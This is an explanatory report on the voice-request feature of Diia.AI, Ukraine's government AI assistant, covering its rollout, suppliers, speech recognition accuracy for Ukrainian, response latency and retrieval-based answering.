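# Voice requests in Diia.AI, Ukraine's AI agent for government services

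## What Ukraine launched in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Diia.AI, the Ukrainian government's AI assistant for public services, began taking spoken requests and answering them aloud. Until then, people had typed their requests. The new feature is on the Diia portal, the website through which Ukrainians deal with the state online (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Just say your request*, 2026). The user presses the sound-wave button on the home page or in an open chat and asks a question. The reply also appears as text, which stays in the chat history. Voice mode is off until the user agrees to it in the settings.

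According to the ministry, users can do everything by voice that they can do in the typed chat, from asking about services to ordering an income certificate. The trade press repeated this description. For example, GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI* draws on the ministry's release and a statement from the developer, and reports no trial by GovInsider's own staff.

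### Diia, its portal and its app

Diia is Ukraine's system of digital documents and public services. UNITED24 Media traces the name to the Ukrainian word for "action", while The Gaze explains it as short for *Derzhava i Ya*, "The State and Me". It began as a way to show basic documents on a smartphone, and people can now marry through it by video link. In August 2026, the new minister of digital transformation, O. Ferchuk, told members of parliament at a committee hearing that Diia had 24 million users, more than 70 services in the mobile app and more than 200 on the portal (*Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації*, 2026).

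Voice requests opened on the Diia portal, which runs in a web browser on a computer or phone and has far fewer users than the mobile app. Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, put the portal at 6 million users a year and mobile use at more than 22 million, in an interview that the ministry summarised in *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025). He called the move into the app the team's biggest challenge because of the load on the system, the links to state databases and, above all, security.

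The app and the portal also offer different services. Ferchuk's team told the committee that some procedures take too many steps for a phone app, so the ministry keeps them on the portal. People can still start these procedures from the app. When they tap the service, Diia logs them in to the portal and shows the portal page in a layout that fits the phone. Users can find it hard to tell whether they are in the app or on the portal, which matters for the dispute over where voice works.

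A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to reply to the words it receives. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A registry is an official state database, such as that of taxpayers or of residence. A language model alone can tell a Diia.AI user what an income certificate is for, but ordering the certificate requires an agent connected to a registry that contains the user's income.

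Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, makes much the same distinction in *Епоха AI-агентів* ("The age of AI agents", 2026), a column for the news agency РБК-Україна. He contrasts older chatbots, which follow a fixed script, with agents that take context into account, make decisions and complete tasks, and he counts Diia.AI among the agents. Support for that label on the portal is limited so far, since the income certificate is the only document in the ministry's list of example voice requests. The other examples are questions and look-ups.

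### From the first promise to the launch

Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, announced the assistant at a technology conference in May 2025. According to the ministry's *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025), he argued that AI had changed what people expect of software and that they now hesitate over anything that does not look like ChatGPT or Gemini. He wanted people to describe their situation and let the agent choose the service. For example, if someone wrote that a rocket had hit their house, the agent would select the state's repair programme, ask for photographs and pass the application to a commission. A test version was due on the portal in June, with voice to follow at an unspecified later date. Komersant Ukrainian's *Voice to public services* reported that by July he was promising that the mobile app would soon process spoken requests.

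The launch missed its June date. Fedorov presented Diia.AI to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on 1 September 2025 and said that its first service, the income certificate, would open that day, according to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025). The portal version was an open beta, an unfinished product that anyone could try, and UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* reported that the app version would follow. The ministry has since called Diia.AI the first national assistant of its kind. Its developer says Guinness World Records accepted a version of that claim, for a government AI assistant that provides public services at national level. The record is for services provided in a chat and does not cover speech.

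The ministry's work on voice became public later the same month, when it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, at a conference in Lviv. The first result was a "digital twin" of Fedorov, a chatbot that answers voice messages in an artificial copy of his voice. Tech.eu's *Ukrainian government taps ElevenLabs to power its ‘agentive state’ vision* listed voice requests in both the Diia portal and the mobile app among the next steps, so the plan included the app from the beginning. In November Fedorov met the head of ElevenLabs, Mati Staniszewski. According to the ministry's report of the meeting, *Voice AI in Diia* (2025), the plan now also covered Mriia, the state's school platform, and Diia.Education, which teaches digital skills.

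In February 2026 Danylo Tsvok, Kyslyi's predecessor as chief AI officer, showed demo versions of two voice products at an ElevenLabs event in London. The ministry's notice, *Ukrainians will be able to communicate with the government by voice* (2026), does not identify the products and says only that they will arrive "soon". Some weeks later the acting minister, Oleksandr Borniakov, said that a speaking AI consultant would first take calls on the ministry's telephone hotline and that Diia.AI on the portal would get speech next, according to dev.ua's *The state gets a voice* (2026). The hotline consultant is a different product from Diia.AI, but the two share a supplier, and reports about one can easily be mistaken for reports about the other.

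Diia.AI reached the mobile app before it accepted voice requests. In March, Tsvok said in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* that the assistant worked on the portal and would reach the app soon. It launched in the app on 14 May 2026, again as an open beta, offering residence certificates for adults and children and payment of traffic fines. The announcement, *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), tells users to tap the Diia.AI icon and write what they need, and does not mention speech. Two months later, the ministry added voice requests to the portal, fourteen months after Fedorov had first raised the idea.

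As a result, voice requests worked on the portal but not in the app, which had more users and newer services. The ministry's list of what people can do by voice on the portal does not include residence certificates or traffic fines.

### Where voice works

The ministry's July announcement named the portal in its headline and never mentioned the app. *Diia.AI Now Supports Voice Conversations*, the announcement from Kitsoft, the Ukrainian company that built the feature, also named only the portal. Kyslyi, writing four weeks after the launch, placed voice on the portal too. So did ZN.UA's *Дія.АI навчилася розуміти голосові запити користувачів* (2026) on launch day, but newspapers were working from the ministry's text and add little evidence. The agreement between the service's owner and its builder matters more, because both had good reason to mention the app, which has more than three times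 the portal's users, if voice had worked there.

Valeriia Koval, the ministry's deputy minister responsible for electronic services including Diia, contradicts them in a column published on the afternoon of the launch, 24 Канал's *Дія стає ближчою* (2026) ("Diia is getting closer"). She wrote that the assistant in the mobile app could already act on spoken requests to check traffic fines, bring up a child's birth certificate, share a vehicle's registration document or make a donation to the armed forces. She also described readers pressing a microphone instead of typing on a smartphone. Her account is too specific to be just loose wording, and given her role, she should know.

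Koval's account is still the less likely one. She told readers to press a microphone, but the ministry's instructions show a sound wave, so she may have been working from an earlier design or describing what the team planned to build. Or she may have meant dictation, since most phone keyboards can turn speech into text in any chat window, even if Diia.AI itself has no voice feature. But she does not mention dictation, and nobody at the ministry seems to have corrected or explained the passage.

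The strongest evidence came five weeks later, at the committee hearing of 20 August. An official said the ministry needed to build one assistant for both platforms, which would keep track of a person's request whether they came in through the app or the website. The official said these were currently architecturally different chats and described merging them as a large task still ahead. The speaker's name is blank in the committee's transcript, but Ferchuk had handed this part of the presentation to Koval, so the words are probably hers. If the chats are separate, developers who have added a voice button to the portal still have to add one to the app separately.

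*Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (EconoTimes, 18 November 2026) reports that in an October update the ministry said people could speak to Diia.AI on the portal and set the end of 2026 as the target for voice in the app. EconoTimes gave no title or exact date for the update, so this is second-hand. It agrees with the July announcement and the August hearing, and a year-end target would make no sense if the app had offered voice since July. Voice in the app was therefore still a plan in mid-November. The missed June beta and the "soon" of July 2025 are reasons not to treat the end of 2026 as settled.

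People probably confuse the portal with the app because a phone can display both. InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026) sent readers to the portal's home page, then described the reply as appearing on the screen of a smartphone or computer. That is compatible with the ministry's account, but a reader who thinks of Diia as a phone app will take it to mean the app. The button for talking to Diia.AI is on the website, even for people using a phone.

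### Who built it and who paid

The ministry owns Diia.AI and announces what it can do. Kitsoft built the portal's chat interface, the feature that lets users switch between speaking and typing in one conversation, the steps for granting microphone access, and the connection between the chat and Diia's services. It had earlier built the base of the assistant on Liquio, its low-code platform, which lets developers assemble a service largely from ready-made parts. *Ukraine adds voice AI to public services* (Andrews, 2026) describes the same division of labour but does not mention ElevenLabs, which the ministry credits with the speech synthesis (turning text into spoken audio).

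Google supplies the language model. When the app version opened in May, the ministry called Google's Gemini the assistant's technological core and wrote that it ran on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. A voice request in Diia.AI therefore depends on at least one Ukrainian contractor and two foreign technology companies.

Foreign aid supported the app version. The ministry credits expert support from UK DIGIT, a British-funded project run by the Eurasia Foundation, and support from EGAP, a Swiss-Ukrainian programme run by the East Europe Foundation. EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones* also credits UK DIGIT. Neither source gives a monetary value for the support.

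Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft named a funder or a price for the voice feature in their launch announcements. The July announcement includes an acknowledgement of British funding, but this covers the website where the ministry published the text. The ministry describes its dealings with ElevenLabs as a "partnership", which leaves unclear whether the company charges for its technology or supplies it free.

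## How the assistant hears and speaks

Users must give permission twice before they can talk to Diia.AI. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine requires them to agree to voice mode in the settings. According to Kitsoft, they must also let the website use the microphone after pressing the sound-wave button.

The ministry and Kitsoft describe what users see when they make a request and get a reply, but say little about what happens in between. LiveKit's developer guide, *Voice agent architecture*, explains that most voice assistants use three models in sequence. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. Diia.AI's published features fit this design, but neither the ministry nor Kitsoft has confirmed that the assistant uses it.

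### From the microphone to text

According to the ministry, people can use voice mode in noisy places because built-in noise cancellation filters out other sounds. The ministry does not say where the filtering happens. Web browsers can suppress background noise before the audio leaves the device, and a supplier can filter it again on its own servers. A filter that removes the hiss of a fan can also remove part of a soft consonant. РБК-Україна, retelling the ministry's text, credited the recognition algorithms instead. That would be a different method, in which developers train the recogniser on noisy recordings so that it can cope with noise without removing it.

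A recogniser for live conversation receives audio in small pieces while the person is still speaking and produces provisional text, which it can revise as more audio arrives. The current live model from ElevenLabs, the ministry's partner for voice, also predicts the most probable next words and punctuation, according to ElevenLabs' *Realtime Speech to Text API*. Prediction helps with stock phrases. After *довідка про* ("certificate of"), the word *доходи* ("income") is a good guess on a government website. Prediction helps much less with a surname or an account number, because the words or digits already spoken reveal little about what comes next.

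The system must also decide when the person has finished. The simplest way is to wait for a silence of fixed length. If the wait is short, the system will cut off people who pause to look for a document or who read out a long number in groups. A longer wait delays every reply. ElevenLabs says its live model uses the words as well as the silence, so a request that breaks off after "my number is" should not count as complete. Developers can also control the end of the request themselves, for example by asking the user to press a button again. The ministry says users press to begin but doesn't mention a press to finish, which suggests Diia.AI detects the end automatically.

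### From text to speech

In a chain of this kind, the recognised text goes to the language model (Google's Gemini in Diia.AI), which writes a reply much as it would to a typed question. The text does not preserve the speaker's tone. This can change the meaning in Ukrainian, where intonation alone can turn *Довідка готова* ("The certificate is ready") into a question. The recogniser has to add the question mark, or the language model will receive a statement. Diia.AI shows an animated sound wave that moves with the user's intonation, but the ministry does not claim that the assistant uses intonation to interpret a request.

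Speech synthesis has its own difficulties in Ukrainian. Ordinary writing doesn't mark stress, so the written word *замок* can mean either a castle or a lock, which are stressed on different syllables. Numerals change their endings with the grammar of the sentence, so a synthesiser has to determine the right form of "5" before pronouncing it. The ministry says that ElevenLabs' technology makes the dialogue feel natural, but a natural-sounding voice can still read out incorrect information, such as a wrong date.

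The ministry has not said whose voice Diia.AI uses or which synthesis model produces it. The assistant's voice at launch could not have come from the latest ElevenLabs model, Eleven v4. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) announced that model and a faster version, Eleven v4 Turbo, on 28 September, more than two months after the launch. The ministry may have adopted either model since.

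The assistant shows its reply on the screen while speaking it, so a person can ask a question aloud, read the answer and type the next message. The ministry does not say whether the saved chat also includes the recogniser's transcript of the user's words. A visible transcript would let users notice a wrong digit before the assistant acts on it.

### What ElevenLabs supplies

Some sources describe ElevenLabs' role more broadly than others. The ministry's launch announcement credits the company with speech synthesis. ElevenLabs' *Transforming Ukraine's employment services with AI voice agents* says its engineers worked with Ukrainian teams on "the voice layer behind Diia.AI", which could also include speech recognition. In the ministry's *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM*, Danylo Tsvok, then its chief AI officer, credited Gemini for Diia.AI and ElevenLabs for voice interaction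 with an AI assistant. GovInsider wrote that ElevenLabs powers the AI voice features.

None of these accounts names an ElevenLabs product in Diia.AI or identifies whose model turns the user's speech into text. ElevenLabs is the more likely supplier because it sells speech recognition and synthesis together. It had also worked on Fedorov's digital twin, which understands spoken input, according to Digital State UA's *Ukrainian government services to «speak» via AI*. But Google could also transcribe the speech. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro came second at transcription, behind ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

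ElevenLabs' developer guide, *ElevenAgents*, lists three ways to add voice to a product. ElevenAgents is a complete platform that coordinates speech recognition, a language model, speech synthesis and a model that times turns. Speech Engine adds speech to a customer's existing text assistant. The company's Realtime models take in speech and produce speech directly. Speech Engine seems the natural choice for Diia.AI, which worked as a text assistant for ten months before it gained a voice. This is only an inference, because ElevenAgents also accepts a customer's own language model, and the plan Fedorov discussed with the company in November 2025 covered both voice and "agentic technologies".

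ElevenLabs does name the product behind another Ukrainian service, the hotline of the State Employment Service, which runs on ElevenAgents. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy announced that assistant in *Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine's First AI Voice Assistant* (2026), six days after voice reached the Diia portal. For the hotline, ElevenLabs reports a factual error rate below 2% and a "time to answer" of 18 seconds, which is how long callers waited for an answer, down from 30 to 40 seconds when people staffed the line. Neither figure measures how well the system recognises speech or how quickly it replies in conversation.

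### One model instead of three

A single model that takes in and produces audio could respond to hesitation or tone that a written transcript loses. It also avoids some of the delay of passing work between models. ElevenLabs argues that many voice systems feel unnatural because developers built them to handle one turn at a time, so the rhythm is wrong and the voice is detached from the content. The company sells the alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison, but callers who have interrupted an automated phone line will recognise the problem.

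The chain is useful for a government service because staff can read exactly what text the language model received and produced, and software can check both before anything reaches the user. With a single audio model, the written version is an extra output that may differ from the sound. But in the chain, a mistake at the first stage passes to all the others. If the recogniser writes the wrong year, the language model will usually treat it as the year the person asked for.

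A chain of separate models would easily explain how the ministry can offer everything in the typed chat by voice too, because the recognised words would enter the same assistant as typed ones. The separate credits for Gemini and speech synthesis also suggest a chain. But this evidence does not rule out a single audio model, which can also supply a transcript and connect to other software.

### How long a reply takes

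The ministry says that Diia.AI answers "instantly". Valeriia Koval, the deputy minister responsible for Diia, wrote in her column for 24 Канал that it answers in seconds. Neither gave a measurement. The difference between an instant answer and one that takes seconds matters more in speech than in a typed chat. Picovoice's *How Voice Agents Work* cites a study of ten languages in which the median gap between one speaker and the next was about 200 milliseconds.

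This rough estimate of response time assumes that Diia.AI uses technology comparable to ElevenLabs'. Soniox's *Speech-to-text benchmarks* (2026) reproduces results from Pipecat, an open test that anyone can rerun, in which ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime took a median of 281 milliseconds from the end of speech to the final text. ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine* puts the time needed to coordinate the models at less than 100 milliseconds. ElevenLabs gives about 75 milliseconds for its fast speech synthesis model, Flash v2.5, excluding network delays. The other values are assumptions.

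| Stage | Illustrative time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audio travels to the servers and back | 100 ms | Assumption |
| Recogniser completes the text | 280 ms | Soniox, for Scribe v2 Realtime |
| System waits to be sure that the person has finished | 300 ms | Assumption |
| Software coordinates the models | 100 ms | ElevenLabs, upper limit |
| Language model begins its reply | 700 ms | Assumption |
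| Synthesiser produces the first sound | 75 ms | ElevenLabs, for Flash v2.5 |
| **Total for a simple question** | **1,555 ms** | |
| Registry returns a record | 1,000 ms | Assumption |
| Language model begins a second reply, using the record | 700 ms | Assumption |
| **Total for a question that needs a registry** | **3,255 ms** | |

On these assumptions, a simple answer would start after about 1.6 seconds and one that needs a state database after about 3.3 seconds. Koval's "seconds" is therefore more believable than "instantly". When a database is needed, the language model and the registry take 2,400 of the 3,255 milliseconds, so even a much faster speech recogniser would make little difference to someone asking about their insurance record.

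The time budget also assumes that the voice starts as soon as the first words of the reply are ready. If the system has to check the whole reply before reading it out, the user must also wait for the rest of the text to be written. For a 60-word reply written at 30 words a second, this would add as much as two seconds.

Developers can hide some of this delay. ElevenLabs says its ElevenAgents platform predicts when a user has finished speaking and can request a reply from the language model early, sometimes making several requests in one turn. The agent can also say a short phrase to fill the silence while another system looks something up. Developers can make the agent finish its explanation before it takes an action with real consequences, such as a payment, so that the user has a chance to interrupt. The ministry has not said whether Diia.AI does any of this, or whether users can interrupt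 the voice.

Newer recognisers should shorten the first part of the wait. ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text for Captions and Editable Transcripts* reports a median delay of 150 milliseconds for Scribe v3 Live, and Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* reports about 128 milliseconds for its live model. Microsoft's figure covers only the model's processing, and ElevenLabs does not explain what its figure includes, so neither can directly replace the 281 milliseconds in the budget.

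### How researchers count recognition errors

The standard measure is the word error rate. A tester compares the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the usual formula:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

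Suppose someone says the ten words "Please order an income certificate for the last three months", and the recogniser writes "Please order income certificate for the last free months now". It has left out "an", replaced "three" with "free" and added "now". Three errors in ten words give an error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds a long passage with more words than the person spoke.

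The formula gives those three errors the same weight, although only one of them matters. A language model will understand the request without "an" and will probably ignore "now", but it may have to guess the period for the certificate. Ukrainian nouns change their endings with grammatical case, and the formula counts a wrong ending as a full error even when the meaning is obvious.

Numbers pose the opposite problem. A Ukrainian taxpayer's number has ten digits. If someone reads it out digit by digit in a 40-word request, and the recogniser's only error is one wrong digit, the word error rate is 1/40, or 2.5%. That would be an excellent score in most tests, but the request contains the wrong tax number. If the recogniser misheard each digit 3% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), so roughly one number in four would contain a mistake.

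Diia.AI may avoid this case. Kitsoft says users can order an income certificate without filling in additional forms, so the tax number probably comes from their logged-in account. A Ukrainian tax number also ends in a check digit, calculated from the other nine, which lets software catch most single-digit mistakes. But a person may still have to say a date, an address or the name of a business, and these have no check digit.

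Researchers have therefore started to score whole requests. For *mu-bench*, Li and Ray (2026) collected 4,270 utterances from 250 phone calls to an AI banking agent, many of them containing names, email addresses or confirmation codes. They used a language model to judge whether each transcript kept the speaker's meaning. Its agreement with human raters was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for a stricter method based on exact word matches. The best of six commercial providers got 11.9% of the utterances wrong. The test covered English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin, so it isn't direct evidence about Ukrainian, but requests to Diia.AI are closer to these calls than to the read-aloud sentences in most recognition tests.

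The Pipecat results give reason for similar caution. Its testers ignore punctuation, filler words and number formats, and count only errors that would change the meaning for a language model. Scribe v2 Realtime had an average error rate of 3.05% on this measure, yet Soniox lists only 80.3% of Scribe's transcripts as perfect, so about one in five had some fault.

For someone choosing between speaking and typing, the effort of correcting mistakes matters more than the average error rate. *SCRIBE* (Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of Indian languages unrelated to ElevenLabs' Scribe, argues that speech replaces typing only when correcting the text takes less effort than typing it. A misheard technical term takes much more effort to fix than a missing comma. Someone who needs four attempts to get a street name across would have done better to type it.

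### Error rates for Ukrainian

Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft has published a word error rate for Diia.AI. The closest thing to an accuracy claim is Koval's remark that the system recognises speech excellently. The available figures are for commercial recognisers in general, and Diia.AI may or may not use one of them.

ElevenLabs' *Free Ukrainian Speech to Text Transcription* gives Ukrainian results only for Scribe v1, an older model. It reports an error rate of 5.5% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. On FLEURS, another set of read sentences, it gives 3.1% in the text and 3.5% in the comparison table, without explaining the difference. In the same table, Gemini Flash 2 from Google, which supplies Diia.AI's language model, has an error rate of 4.0%, slightly higher than Scribe v1's.

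A rival company got a much less flattering result. Soniox (2025) tested ten providers on 45 to 70 minutes of YouTube audio in each of 60 languages, with transcripts that people had written and checked twice. In Ukrainian, Scribe v1 had an error rate of 13.5%. Soniox's own model came first with 8.5%, and Google's had 18.3%. Three models appear in both companies' Ukrainian tests:

| Model | Read sentences, tested by ElevenLabs | YouTube audio, tested by Soniox |
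|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Deepgram Nova-2 | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 9.5% | 14.0% |

All three did worse on YouTube, as expected when people speak freely and in varied conditions. ElevenLabs' lead over Whisper also shrank from six percentage points to half a point. At 130 words a minute, half a point in a test this long is about 30 to 45 words, too few to rank the two models with any confidence. Soniox chose the videos and sells a competing product, which is a reason for caution about its own first place. It had less reason to favour Whisper over ElevenLabs, so the fall in ElevenLabs' lead is the more credible part of its result.

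Both sets of results predate the models now on sale. Before the Diia launch, ElevenLabs already had a faster model for live speech, Scribe v2 Realtime. The company's *Introducing Scribe v2 Realtime* reports 93.5% accuracy across 30 European and Asian languages but gives no separate figure for Ukrainian. ElevenLabs now says that Scribe v3 Live makes 43% fewer errors than that model. Developers specify the model version in their code, so the release of Scribe v3 Live would not necessarily have improved Diia.AI.

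Averages over many languages are a poor guide to accuracy in Ukrainian. ElevenLabs reports that Scribe v3 has an error rate of 12.4% across 102 languages and 5.5% across 58, and much of that gap comes from the choice of languages. Results also depend on who runs the test. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average error rate of 5.2% for Microsoft's recogniser over 60 languages on FLEURS, while ElevenLabs reports 7.5% for the same recogniser over 60 languages and 6.5% for its own Scribe v3. Each company found that its own model was the best. Microsoft includes Ukrainian among its 60 languages but reports only the average.

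Part of the disagreement may come from how testers tidy transcripts before counting errors. They have to decide, for example, whether "5" and "five" are the same word. Soniox removed punctuation and ignored capital letters in its 2025 test, so it would not count a missing question mark, which could turn a Ukrainian question into a statement. Mistral, a French AI company, released the software it uses to standardise transcripts in different languages when it presented its new recogniser on 1 December 2026, according to its *Voxtral Transcribe 3*. Companies' figures would be easier to compare if testers all used the same software.

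### Noise, accents and mixed speech

The clearest evidence on everyday Ukrainian speech comes from podcasts. *Transcribe, Align and Segment* (2024) tested an Nvidia recogniser for Ukrainian and found an error rate of 9.6% on the read sentences of Common Voice and 30.6% on podcasts. The researchers then trained another model on about 50 hours of each kind of recording. It did significantly better on podcasts, kept a low error rate on read sentences, and coped better with background noise, music and foreign names. The Nvidia recogniser is now old, so its results are no reason to expect Diia.AI to get three words in ten wrong. The experiment does show that a recogniser can do well on read sentences but poorly on natural speech, and that training on suitable recordings can correct much of the problem.

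Accents and age are harder to assess. ElevenLabs lists central, western, eastern and southern accents of Ukrainian but gives no error rate for each. Soniox says its recordings include a range of accents and speaking styles but reports one number for the whole language. Neither company reports results by age. An average error rate of 13.5% could therefore mean that the recogniser works about equally well for everyone, or that it works well for most people and badly for a minority.

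Many Ukrainians also mix Ukrainian with Russian, in varieties known as *surzhyk*. According to *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025), a typical sentence is Ukrainian apart from a few Russian words, often nouns. ElevenLabs says Scribe v2 Realtime can detect a change of language mid-conversation. That helps someone who asks one question in Ukrainian and the next in Russian. But *surzhyk* mixes the languages within a sentence, and some words have no agreed spelling, so a tester first has to decide what the correct transcript would be.

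*Towards an automatic recognition of mixed languages* (2019) collected examples of *surzhyk* from different parts of Ukraine and wrote rules to identify its verbs, but the rules are of limited help here because they work on text, not sound. Even a perfect transcript may not be enough, because the language model may also have trouble with Russian words. The 2025 study, which asked language models about regional dishes, found that two families of models, Qwen and Llama, did worse in Ukrainian when Ukrainian texts used Russian names for a dish alongside the standard one. Someone who uses a Russian word for a document could have the same difficulty with Diia.AI, whether they say the word or type it.

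## How it works out an answer

In a column for 24 Канал, Valeriia Koval wrote that users could ask the voice assistant which documents they need to register as a sole trader, and it would give them an exhaustive list. The right list depends on who is asking. For example, Ukrainian law lets people register from the age of 16, but anyone without full legal capacity must also provide notarised consent from their parents.

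Once speech recognition turns the question into text, Diia.AI has to find the relevant rules and put them into a reply. The ministry has described parts of this process in an op-ed, press notices and conference talks, but has not published a full technical account.

### Finding the official text

The question first goes through a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe or off-topic requests. Fedorov wrote in *Diia.AI*, an op-ed from launch week in September 2025, that all queries are filtered this way to stop potentially harmful or suspicious content. Some developers build such filters from lists of forbidden phrases, while others train a small model to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The sole-trader question should pass either kind.

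A filter can also block harmless requests. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, the AI centre's technical director, Ovcharenko, expected a few weeks after launch that the portal assistant would receive 300,000 requests a month. The team had planned for half that. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of requests, 3,000 harmless ones would go unanswered each month. Voice increases this risk because one misheard word can make a harmless question look suspicious.

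After the gateway hides any personal data, software retrieves official texts on the subject and gives them to the language model with the question. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Ovcharenko's *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, the abstract of a conference talk, presents it as the team's way to fight misinformation. Denys Korovin, a product manager at the same centre, promised to explain the portal assistant's RAG architecture in a talk, *AI as a Product*.

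Neither abstract explains how the search works. In the most common design, developers cut the official texts into passages of a few paragraphs. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converts each passage into such a list. When a question arrives, the same model converts the question, and the software compares it with every passage:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

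Here q is the list of numbers for the question and p is the list for a passage. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. A score near 1 means the arrows point in almost the same direction, so the texts are probably about the same subject.

For the sole-trader question, a page on registering a business might score 0.86, a page on closing one 0.83, and a page on income certificates 0.41. The first two scores are close because the pages use mostly the same words. A small change in the wording of the question could reverse their order, and if the software passed on only the top result, the language model would receive instructions for closing a business. Developers therefore usually send several passages, though this also gives the model more irrelevant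 text that it could wrongly include in its answer.

Retrieval can find only what someone has written and kept up to date. In October 2025, the ministry said in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) that Diia.AI could advise on over 200 public services. Five months later, it gave the number as more than 150 in *A global case study from Google* (2026). The ministry did not explain the difference, so how much official material the assistant can search is unclear.

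### Why a fluent answer can be false

The language model, Google's Gemini, receives the question, the retrieved passages and the developers' instructions. It writes the reply one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next piece is, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

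Developers train the model by adjusting it until it predicts large amounts of existing text well. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, but it learns grammar and tone more easily than the details of Ukrainian business registration.

Suppose the reply so far is "You will need your passport and your". The model might give "tax number", the correct continuation, a probability of 85% and "photograph" 6%, and divide the rest among other words. Many offices ask for photographs, so the wrong word sounds as natural as the right one. If the software picks words in proportion to their probabilities, it will wrongly list a photograph in about one reply in 17. Developers call a fluent false statement like this a hallucination.

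The random choice of words also helps explain a warning in the launch op-ed. Fedorov wrote that Diia.AI may give different answers to identical questions because it adapts to wording and context. Earlier messages in a chat can change the reply. But if two people open new chats and ask the same question in the same words, any difference between the answers would come mainly from chance. Developers can reduce this variation by having the model always choose the most probable word, which would make all answers more consistent, including wrong ones.

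If retrieval gives the model a passage listing the required documents, "tax number" becomes much more probable and "photograph" much less. But the model still calculates probabilities, and it can mix the passage with something it learned in training, such as another country's procedure or an older Ukrainian rule.

Other errors come from the retrieved passages. If a rule changes and nobody updates the page, retrieval will supply the old rule and the model will probably repeat it. A passage may also be correct but written for adults, in which case a 17-year-old would receive a list of correct items that leaves out parental consent.

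A second guardrail can check the reply before the user sees or hears it. One method is to ask another language model whether the retrieved passages support each statement. This would probably catch the photograph, which no passage mentions, but it would miss the absent consent form, because it checks only the statements in the reply. It is unknown whether Diia.AI checks its replies, because Fedorov described a filter for users' queries only, and Ovcharenko's abstract mentions guardrails but not where in the process they are used.

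Errors at different stages compound. If retrieval found the right passage 95% of the time and the model reported it correctly 97% of the time, about 92% of typed questions would get a correct answer (0.95 × 0.97). If speech recognition preserved the meaning of 90% of spoken questions, only about 83% of them would get a correct answer. These percentages are assumptions, but they show why tests of the typed chat would be a poor measure of how often spoken questions get the right answer.

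### Which version of Gemini

In October 2025 the ministry said that Diia.AI used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform. Its later announcements were less specific, naming "Gemini Flash" in March 2026, only "Gemini" in the May announcement of the app, and no language model in the July announcement of voice requests.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is unlikely to have answered any spoken requests. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, a list from May 2026, gave 1 June as its retirement date. Customers cannot use a model after it is retired, and requests to it typically return an error. Diia.AI began accepting voice requests six weeks after that date. Google had already postponed the retirement at least once, since a developer on its forum, Cristobal, reported an earlier date of 5 February in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*. Another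 postponement is possible, but a ministry running a national service would be taking a serious risk by counting on one.

When Diia.AI reached the app, the most likely replacement was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in the same line. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash five days later, on 19 May. By mid-August it had also introduced Gemini 3.7 Flash for business and developers, according to ZN.UA's *Google представила Gemini 3.7 Flash для бізнесу та розробників*.

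The version running now is not public, so the ministry could have moved to either of these or could still be using 2.5 Flash. Google said in its May list that it would not retire that model before 16 October. A customer who posted *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency* on another Google forum had been told the model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" that month, which suggests that some customers can keep it longer.

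Some descriptions still name the old model, 2.0 Flash. One is Apolitical's *Diia.AI*, an undated case study written with help from AI, which describes voice as a feature "now being added". The name probably comes from the launch material, so the case study is weak evidence that the ministry kept 2.0 Flash.

A new model version can change the answers even when the official texts stay the same, because it may follow the same instructions differently. Google Cloud tells customers to test all critical features when they switch versions. The ministry has not published the date of its switch or any test results from before and after it.

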